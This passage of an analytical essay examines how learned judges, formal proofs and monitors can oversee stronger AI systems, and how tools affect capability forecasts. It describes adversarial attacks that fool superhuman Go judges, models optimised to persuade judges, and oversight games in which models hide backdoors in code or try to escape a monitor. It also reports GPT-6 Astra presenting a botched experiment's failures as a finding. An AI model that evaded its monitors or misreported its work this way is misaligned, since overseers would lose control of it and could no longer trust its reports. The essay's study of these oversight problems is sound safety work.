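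Supporters can also settle for proving something weaker. It may be impossible to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, but much easier to prove that a DNA synthesis machine's software lets it make only sequences on an approved list. Whoever draws up the list then has the difficult job of judging which sequences are harmless. That person can still get it wrong, but the AI can't get around the list with a clever argument.

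Dickson also argues that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the factory followed the design, or that nobody has altered the machine since. People would have to inspect the machine repeatedly. Tegmark and Omohundro would rely on hardware that detects tampering and erases the secret keys it needs to operate. That would make cheating harder, but the claim that a sensor will notice every attempt is again a claim about the physical world.

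Writing the specification may be harder still. Engineers can state that a voltage must stay within limits, but "do not harm anyone" has no accepted formal version. Miranda is unusually optimistic and thinks most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be put into mathematics. Nobody has come close to doing this, and experts' trouble with definitions in pure mathematics suggests it would be slow work.

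The objections are strongest against attempts to prove that a general agent will be safe whatever it does. They are much weaker in areas such as power grids, chips and software, where engineers already trust their models.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put the approach into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed for ARIA, a British government research agency. The original plan had three strands: building tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, training AI to use those tools, and trying the results in areas such as energy networks. The finished product would be a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's decisions through only when there is a proof that they are safe enough.

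By early 2026, ARIA had dropped a planned £18 million grant for a new organisation to develop the specialised AI, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably be able to use the tools anyway. It chose to put more effort into the tools themselves. General models learned to write Lean quickly in 2026, so this seems to have been a sensible bet. The programme still has to help people write world models and specifications that they have good reason to believe, a problem that faster proving doesn't solve.

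## Whether a learned expert can judge a general model

A lot of useful work has no formal statement that a program could check. Nobody can prove that a quiet move in the middle of a chess game was good, but Stockfish can judge it far better than any person. Researchers already use Stockfish to grade general models' answers to chess puzzles.

The same arrangement might work elsewhere, with a specialised model that is very good at one kind of work judging a general model's attempts at it. Whether people should rely on such a judge depends on how often it is wrong, how its mistakes affect which answer it picks from thousands, and whether anyone can understand its verdicts.

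### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad play

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program built solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of 1,000 games, even though KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

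Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, but it beats KataGo by reaching a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed just before the decisive loss, often by a single move. This is worrying for oversight, because a Go program acting as a judge would provide an estimate of who is winning.

More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

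People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then, playing online without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

Ordinary good play is much less effective. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But Shin had a head start of two stones, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). A month later, the former world number one Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the top programs by playing as if they were stupid (凤凰网, 2026, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*). This is only a remark,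 but it suggests that the weakness hasn't gone away.

### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include positions of the kind that had caused it trouble in its training. A later network won all 50 games against the original adversary while searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against that same network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move.

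In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on newer networks and tried two other defences. First, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. Second, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, in case the network's design had caused the problem. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

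| Defence | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known bad positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| The same with more positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row found a new weakness, while the other three exploited variations of the old one. Training the adversaries in the first and third rows took about 6% and less than 5%, respectively, of the computation used to train the programs they beat.

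The defences did make attacks harder. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo could beat the adversary it had just trained against in more than 95% of games. The 81% win rate in the third row fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, though a different adversary, trained for longer, still won 42% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Nobody has yet shown that such training gives full protection, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

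Go should have been an easy case for a learned expert. KataGo is far better than any human, its opponent can only place a stone or pass, and every game it trains on is against an opponent trying to win. A judge of essays or business plans would face many more kinds of strange answers, and would probably start with less skill.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked. An overseer could keep a judge private, which would help, but perhaps not completely. The original adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Secrecy also effectively ends once a developer uses the judge's scores to train the model it is judging.

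### Finding mistakes without knowing the answer

People can catch some of a judge's mistakes even when they can't tell which answer is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave chess engines pairs of positions that must have the same value. If a player has only one legal move, for example, the position is worth the same before and after that move. Leela Chess Zero scores positions from −1 to +1. If it gives the two positions very different scores, at least one score must be wrong.

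The table shows how often Leela's two scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Change to the position | Pairs tested | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' pieces | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

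Large contradictions were rare, but some were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

Searching eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish also failed some examples of every check. When Fluri and colleagues used a program to search for contradictions, it found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. A low failure rate on ordinary positions is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do on answers that someone has selected or designed to fool it.

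The same method can test a general model directly. In 2023, GPT-4 estimated the probability of future events and, separately, of their opposites. Each pair should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases. Asking the model to consider both versions together reduced this to 2.9%. But rewording a question then changed the estimate by more than 20 points in 17.3% of cases, up from 12.5%, so better results on one check may not mean better judgement overall.

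Passing every check doesn't show that a judge is right either. A chess program that scored every position as 0 would never contradict itself.

### Choosing from many answers

A judge's rare mistakes matter most when right answers are rare too. Suppose a share p of a model's answers is right, and the judge accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted answer is right is

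p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a model writes 100,000 answers to hard problems and 1,000 of them are right. A judge that accepts every right answer and one in a thousand wrong ones lets through 99 wrong answers, so about 91% of the accepted answers are right. If it instead accepts one in a hundred wrong answers, it lets through 990, and only about half of the accepted answers are right.

| Right answers before judging | Judge accepts 1% of wrong answers | Judge accepts 0.1% of wrong answers |
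|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.1% |

A judge that is excellent on easy work can therefore be nearly useless on hard work. This is a problem for oversight, since people most need help with tasks that are hard to solve. A sound checker avoids this problem because it never accepts a wrong answer, so its f is zero.

In OpenAI's protein experiment, for example, only 10.9% of the designs that passed the specialised models' screening bound to their targets. The screening may still have been very useful, if a much smaller share of the original candidates would have bound, but laboratory tests were still needed to determine which ones did.

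*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the same formula to the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This share rises with the number of attempts a model needs before the judge accepts one. If a judge accepts 1% of wrong answers and first accepts one of the model's answers on about the hundredth attempt, the judge's mistakes alone could easily explain the acceptance. When human experts rechecked accepted answers to mathematical problems, they found more false ones where the model had needed more attempts. Language models that did the same rechecking underestimated the problem.

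More attempts can therefore leave a user worse off. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines models that keep writing programs until one passes tests that can miss subtle bugs. The models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts mostly go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If wrong programs do enough harm, the user is better off not having the model make any attempts.

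Using several judges catches more wrong answers if the judges make different mistakes. If two judges each accept 1% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of wrong answers will get past both. In the example where 1% of answers are right, 99% of the answers that both accept would then be right. But similar judges tend to make similar mistakes. The weakness in KataGo also appeared in at least five other Go programs and in the transformer version, and two separate panels of models credited the same flawed olympiad proofs from NVIDIA's system.

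### Optimising against the judge

The formula treats f as fixed, but f depends on which wrong answers the judge is given. If a developer picks the highest-scoring answers, or trains a model to get high scores, the wrong answers that remain will increasingly be ones the judge overrates. The judge will then accept a much larger share of them, even though it hasn't changed.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens with a small example in which a model can give three answers to a question and the judge slightly overrates the worst.

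| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge looks useful when the model gives only a few answers, because it correctly scores A above B and C rarely appears. A single answer has an average quality of 0.74. If the model gives four answers and the judge picks the one it scores highest, the average rises to 0.84, mostly from choosing A over B. With ten answers the average falls to 0.81, and with a hundred it falls to 0.47, because C has almost certainly appeared and the judge always picks it. A developer who watched only the judge's scores would see them rise throughout.

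*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment. True quality kept improving with the number of attempts, reaching 0.83, when a sound checker ran the answers and chose the best one. With a learned judge choosing instead, quality peaked at around 512 attempts and fell to 0.10 at 2,048.

Training a model against a judge can have the same effect. In one experiment from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), researchers rewarded a model only for persuading a judge, and stopped when fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then added some of its right and wrong answers to the judge's training data and started another round. In later rounds, the model took longer to find answers that fooled the judge, and larger judges became robust in fewer rounds. As with KataGo, retraining the judge delayed the failure but did not rule it out.

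A learned judge is therefore safest when it has little influence on the answers it sees. An overseer could use it to choose among a few attempts, keep its scores out of training, and have people recheck a random sample of the answers it accepts. Of these measures, only the rechecking shows how many accepted answers are wrong.

### QUEEN: a language model that reads a chess network

When a chess engine scores a move at −0.8, a person has no way to judge whether the score is one of the engine's rare mistakes. An explanation might help, and in October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton released QUEEN, a chess model designed to provide one. It combines a Leela Chess Zero network, which processes the board position, with a small general language model, which writes a recommended move, the expected line of play and the reasons for the move.

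The researchers first used their questions about the board to train the connection between the two parts. They then improved the explanations over seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN explained the position after each of its three most promising moves, another language model merged these explanations into one for the original position, and QUEEN trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess and well above those of the two strongest general models in the test.

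The rating comes from 32 games, four against each of eight engines. Bhaskar and colleagues give no margin of error, but with so few games it is probably more than 100 points in either direction. The Leela network alone is rated 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), so QUEEN loses some of the network's skill in turning that skill into words.

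The 514 in that headline is the rating of an early version that the researchers trained without the Leela network, before any of the seven rounds. Comparing it with the finished QUEEN exaggerates what the network contributes, since the version with the network was rated 1782 at the same stage. The rating method also gives 514 to a model that loses all 32 games. Another early version, which kept the network but skipped the questions about the board, got the same rating.

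QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol graded them from 1 to 5 on how correctly they used chess ideas such as forks and pins. QUEEN scored 2.76, compared with 3.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol itself. No human players graded the explanations, and a model grading its own answers may favour them. Bhaskar and colleagues still accept that the weakness is real, and suggest it arises because an invented idea in one round can end up in the training data for the next.

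The expected lines of play also contained errors. On 1,000 positions from human games, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but the whole line did so only 66.6% of the time, so a reader would often get a good move with flawed reasoning behind it.

It is also unclear whose judgement QUEEN explains. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the Leela network 53.8% of the time, though the two would probably differ less often where only one move is good. The researchers see the disagreement as a good sign, because it suggests that QUEEN doesn't simply copy the network's choice and make up reasons afterwards. But an overseer who wants to know why the network prefers a move can't assume that QUEEN's text gives the network's reasons.

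### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Another way to understand a judge is to learn some of its concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was not trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

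Researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line from the same search, then looked for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line. They kept a pattern only if another AI got better at similar positions after seeing examples of it, and if the pattern contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

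Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again on new positions. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time. In one example, most players would attack the enemy king with a rook, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare a slow regrouping on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned from examples instead of explanations.

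This is encouraging, though the study had only four participants, and few fields have experts as strong as these. The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero, and a person who learns to agree with a system may learn its mistakes too. The Go studies show why an independent view is valuable, since KataGo misjudged positions that a novice could learn to handle after a short explanation.

### Overseeing a stronger system

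Stockfish can judge a general model's chess because it is much stronger at chess. For most work, though, the overseer will be weaker than the system it oversees. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the gap in strength matters by having language models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get past the other.

In Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer among the players. In Debate, a judge hears two models argue for opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, an inspector looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. The researchers gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and compared both with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

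They used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent with a general rating 400 points higher. The estimates account for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

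Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, success generally falls as the gap grows.

A chain can help because each step is smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is rated 500 points above the first overseer in general and has a 300-point advantage in the game. If ratings in the game rise one for one with general ratings, direct oversight works about 15% of the time. With one model in between, each step works about 43% of the time, so both work about 18% of the time. With two models in between, all three steps work about 16% of the time.

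Whether general ability helped the overseer more than the model being overseen depended on the task. In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no more successful as debaters, which favours the overseer. In Backdoor Code, stronger models improved much more as attackers than as inspectors because they more often produced a flaw that worked. They were no better at hiding it from the inspector.

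These were simplified games between models from 2025 or earlier, and the opponents were deceptive only because they were prompted to be. So the percentages are a poor guide to how often oversight of current systems would fail. The finding that the same gain in general ability helps overseers in some tasks and their opponents in others is more likely to remain true.

Engels and colleagues used only general models as overseers, so they did not test whether a narrow expert could do better, or whether skill in one domain carries over to overseeing another. In their approach, success depends on the two sides' ratings in the particular game, which suggests that a specialist could oversee a system with far more general ability, as Stockfish does in chess. But Stockfish can't read a program, so its chess rating is no reason to expect it to find a flaw in one. A developer who wanted learned judges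 for chess, code and protein design would have to test each one on its own kind of work, against models that were trying to fool it.

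## Forecasting what general models can do with tools

Forecasters, like overseers, can't assume that a model's skill at one kind of work will carry over to another. They also have to decide which tools to take into account. A bare-model score, measured with no other programs for the model to call, directly predicts how well the model will do the same sort of task if it can't get or make tools. But most people who deploy agents let them at least run code, so most forecasts need more than a bare-model score.

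When a good solver exists and the problem is easy to state, a model's score without tools understates what it can do with them. An agent that could download Stockfish and pass moves to it would play roughly as well as Stockfish, whichever leading model it used. A new model might play 500 rating points better without tools and still not make that agent any stronger.

When no solver exists for a task, a model's score without tools is a better guide to what it can do with them, and we can infer little from a solver's success on other tasks. A web browser or a spreadsheet might help an agent draft a paper for a company's board, but we can only learn how much by testing agents on that kind of work.

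Many jobs fall between the two. For example, a constraint solver can do the search when planning a hospital rota, but the model first has to identify the ward's rules.

### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common scale for the value of tools and other improvements made after a model's main training. This scale, called compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the model's training computation would have had to increase for it to do equally well without the improvement.

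Suppose each doubling of training computation adds 8 percentage points to a model's score, so models trained with 1, 2, 4 and 8 units score 30%, 38%, 46% and 54%. If a solver raises the smallest model's score from 30% to 46%, that model matches one trained with 4 times the computation, so the gain is 4. If the same solver raises the largest model's score from 54% to 58%, it adds half as much as a doubling would, so the gain is about 1.4. The gain therefore depends on the model and the test as well as the tool.

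Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. They estimated that most of the improvements they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Any further training an improvement required typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) helps explain such large figures. The researchers taught GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, to call simple tools such as a calculator. On one set of arithmetic word problems, its score rose from 7.5% to 40.4%, while the much larger GPT-3 scored 14.0%. GPT-3 had used roughly 20 times as much computation in training and still did worse, so the gain on that test was probably equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. With its tools switched off, the retrained model scored 14.8%, so some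 of the improvement came from the extra training.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Current models can do such sums without help, so a calculator would barely improve their results on the same problems.

Later experiments have mostly reported changes in score without converting them into training computation. The conversion requires a series of models that differ only in their amount of training, and companies rarely publish enough detail for that. A cruder method is to compare the gain from a tool with the gain from switching to a better model. In the scheduling and routing experiments by Wang, Song and colleagues, the CP-SAT solver raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 29% to 44%, but GPT-5.3-Codex reached 63% by writing its own search. The solver therefore helped less than switching models. In chess the tool would help more, since a weak model with Stockfish would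 beat any model without it.

Jones's work on the board game Hex comes closest to a careful measurement of compute-equivalent gain, though it predates the term. Searching 15 times as many positions was worth about ten times as much training, so the extra search had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10. There is no such figure for Stockfish, because nobody knows how much training a language model would need to match it unaided.

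### Two planners with different strengths

A single score can also hide how well two systems would work together. In the planning experiment by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks and the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234, but each did better in four of the eight domains.

| | Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile, Spanner | Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban, Transport | Total |
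|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 148 | 97 | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 103 | 131 | 234 |
| Better of the two in each domain | 148 | 131 | 279 |

Picking the better system in each domain gives a total of 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. No system achieved this total, and nobody could have known before the test which system would do better in each domain. The total does illustrate that the two systems have complementary strengths.

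Taking the higher of two scores always raises the total a little, even if the differences are due to chance. Gemini's second run, which used scrambled names, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Picking the better of its two runs in each domain gives 249 tasks, only four more than the first run alone. The planner's contribution is much larger, so it is unlikely to be luck.

An operator could also avoid guessing which system will do better by running both on every task and keeping any plan that the validator VAL accepts. This would solve at least as many tasks in each domain as the better system did, and so at least 279 overall. Running the planner first and calling Gemini only for the 126 tasks the planner failed to solve would take less compute.

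This arrangement works so well partly because the tasks were already in PDDL, which most real requests are not.

### Why a perfect solver does not make a perfect system

When a problem is stated in ordinary language, the model has to complete several steps before and after the solver runs. The rates below, invented for illustration, give its chance of succeeding at each step if the earlier steps succeeded.

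| Step | Success rate | Failures per 100 tasks | What the user gets after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise that a solver would help | 0.95 | 5.0 | The model's own attempt |
| State the problem correctly | 0.90 | 9.5 | A solution to a different problem |
| Run the solver | 0.99 | 0.9 | An error or no answer |
| Interpret the output | 0.95 | 4.2 | A wrong account of a correct solution |

The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.80. A solver that never failed would raise this only to 0.81. If the model instead stated problems correctly 99% of the time, up from 90%, the figure would rise to 0.88. Once a solver is very good, further progress depends mainly on the general model.

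The model's own attempts will sometimes be right. If it can solve 60% of such tasks unaided, it will solve three of the five where it overlooked the solver, and the system's overall success rate will be about 83%.

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. Only about 1 task in 100 ends with an error or no answer, while about 14 in 100 end with a wrong answer that seems to be backed by a reliable solver.

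Performance with tools can therefore jump suddenly. Suppose one generation of models states problems correctly 20% of the time and the next does so 90% of the time. If the other rates stay the same, the chance of completing all four steps rises from 18% to 80%, although the solver hasn't changed. A forecaster who tracked only bare-model scores might not predict the jump.

A long project may need many such calls. If each has an independent 80% chance of success and nobody catches the errors, ten in a row will all succeed only about 11% of the time. Agents that test their work can do better because they can notice some mistakes and try again. But the calculation shows why success on single problems is weak evidence about long projects.

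### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A score can change greatly even when the model gets no new tools, because the harness also determines what the model remembers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

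The first, ARC Prize's Standard harness, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so the model can continue from earlier work.

The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare them row by row.

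| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter, the model scored higher with its reasoning turned off than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. It also cost less at every setting. On games it solved with both harnesses, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. Much of its difficulty with the Standard harness was therefore probably in keeping track of a long game through its own notes, rather than in understanding the games.

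Both scores are valid. As ARC Prize explains, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter score should probably get more weight in forecasts of what OpenAI's customers will be able to do.

Mixing the two would be misleading, though. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists the 99.9% beside 7.8% for its older GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness, which changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", but the footnote doesn't mention the other two models. If they ran with the Standard harness, the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%, still more than twice Claude Opus 5's.

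ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict how patrols would move, and compare those predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

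### Whether the gains carry over to open-ended work

All these examples have exact rules or a clear test of success. Some researchers doubt that progress on such tasks is strong evidence of how well AI can do the rest of people's work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

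Kapoor and colleagues are mainly concerned about forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Most tests of that ability use tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly at those. When the researchers had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

Tests at the research group Epoch AI support the same conclusion. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how colleagues gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and a Google account, so the tests measured what models can do with general tools. Each got about as much background as a new employee would, with one attempt at each task and no human help.

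In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why tools don't solve this problem. Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code ran, and the failure count may well have been right, but Astra misinterpreted the output. A solver wouldn't have helped, because there was no formal statement of a good experiment to give it.

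In November, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard for employees either (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

A model that leads in one domain doesn't always lead in another, even when results in both can be checked. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The software gap is small, but it is a reason not to treat a mathematics record as a measure of ability in other domains.

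The best reply is that a model can make a lot of progress towards a standard while still failing it. A model that improves from meeting 40% of an employer's requirements to 65% fails both times, then starts to replace human work once it meets nearly all of them. This has already happened with basic chart-making at Epoch. Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They expect more tasks to follow.

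Open-ended jobs also contain checkable parts. An analyst who has to decide which question to study still needs correct code and arithmetic, and tools can help with both. A model that gets better at those parts may save time before it can do the whole job, although someone still has to find and fix its mistakes.

There is some evidence that skill can also carry over to less familiar tasks. Within six months, frontier models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Researchers at Epoch then tested models on a sequel released in 2026, which the models would know less about. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, while top human players win about 95%. The result suggests that the model hadn't merely memorised the first game, but a card game with fixed rules is very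 different from open-ended research.

The sceptics have the better case about what current models can do unsupervised in this kind of work. Their claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess, because that requires giving successive models the same open-ended tasks and recording how close each comes to completing them. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly, and they themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. Until there are more of these results, a forecaster shouldn't infer from a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 that a model can run a research project, or from a rejected paper that models won't be able to in two years.

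### What an informative test would report

A useful test would include results both with and without tools. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include a test of finding items on a screen, labeled "no tools", and a set of difficult academic questions, labeled "w/ tools". These labels help, but each test has results for only one condition, so readers can't work out what the tools added.

Testing the same tasks under four conditions would separate the main sources of failure. The success rates here follow from the invented four-step example, in which the model solves 60% of the tasks unaided.

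| Condition | Success rate | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60% | – |
| Model with a computer and a solver available, but no hint to use it | 83% | How much the tools help in practice |
| Model told to use the solver | 85% | How often the model overlooks the solver |
| Solver given a correct formal statement, with its output read correctly | 99% | How often the model misstates the problem or misreads the output |

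Someone who saw only the first row would underestimate the system, and someone who saw only the last would overestimate it.

The report should also give the cost, since a small improvement in a score may not be worth a large bill. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on a general index, but at about 15% of the cost per task, a difference that scores alone would not show. For systems with tools, the cost should include the solver's computing time and any human help, such as the prompts a researcher gave the agents that wrote chess engines.

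Finally, the report should identify who supplied the tool. A model that finds or writes a solver by itself can probably do the same for similar problems. If the testers installed the solver and told the model to use it, the result applies only where someone will do the same. If specialists built a system for one benchmark, its score may be of little use for predicting performance on other tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* therefore puts purpose-built competition systems in a separate category.

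The right conditions also depend on what the forecast is for. A company choosing software should test the tools its staff will have. A government that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power grid should assume that an attacker will add the best tools available, including ones that appear after the model's release. Davidson and colleagues warned that such additions are cheap enough for many people to develop, so a test on release day may underestimate what the same model can do a year later.
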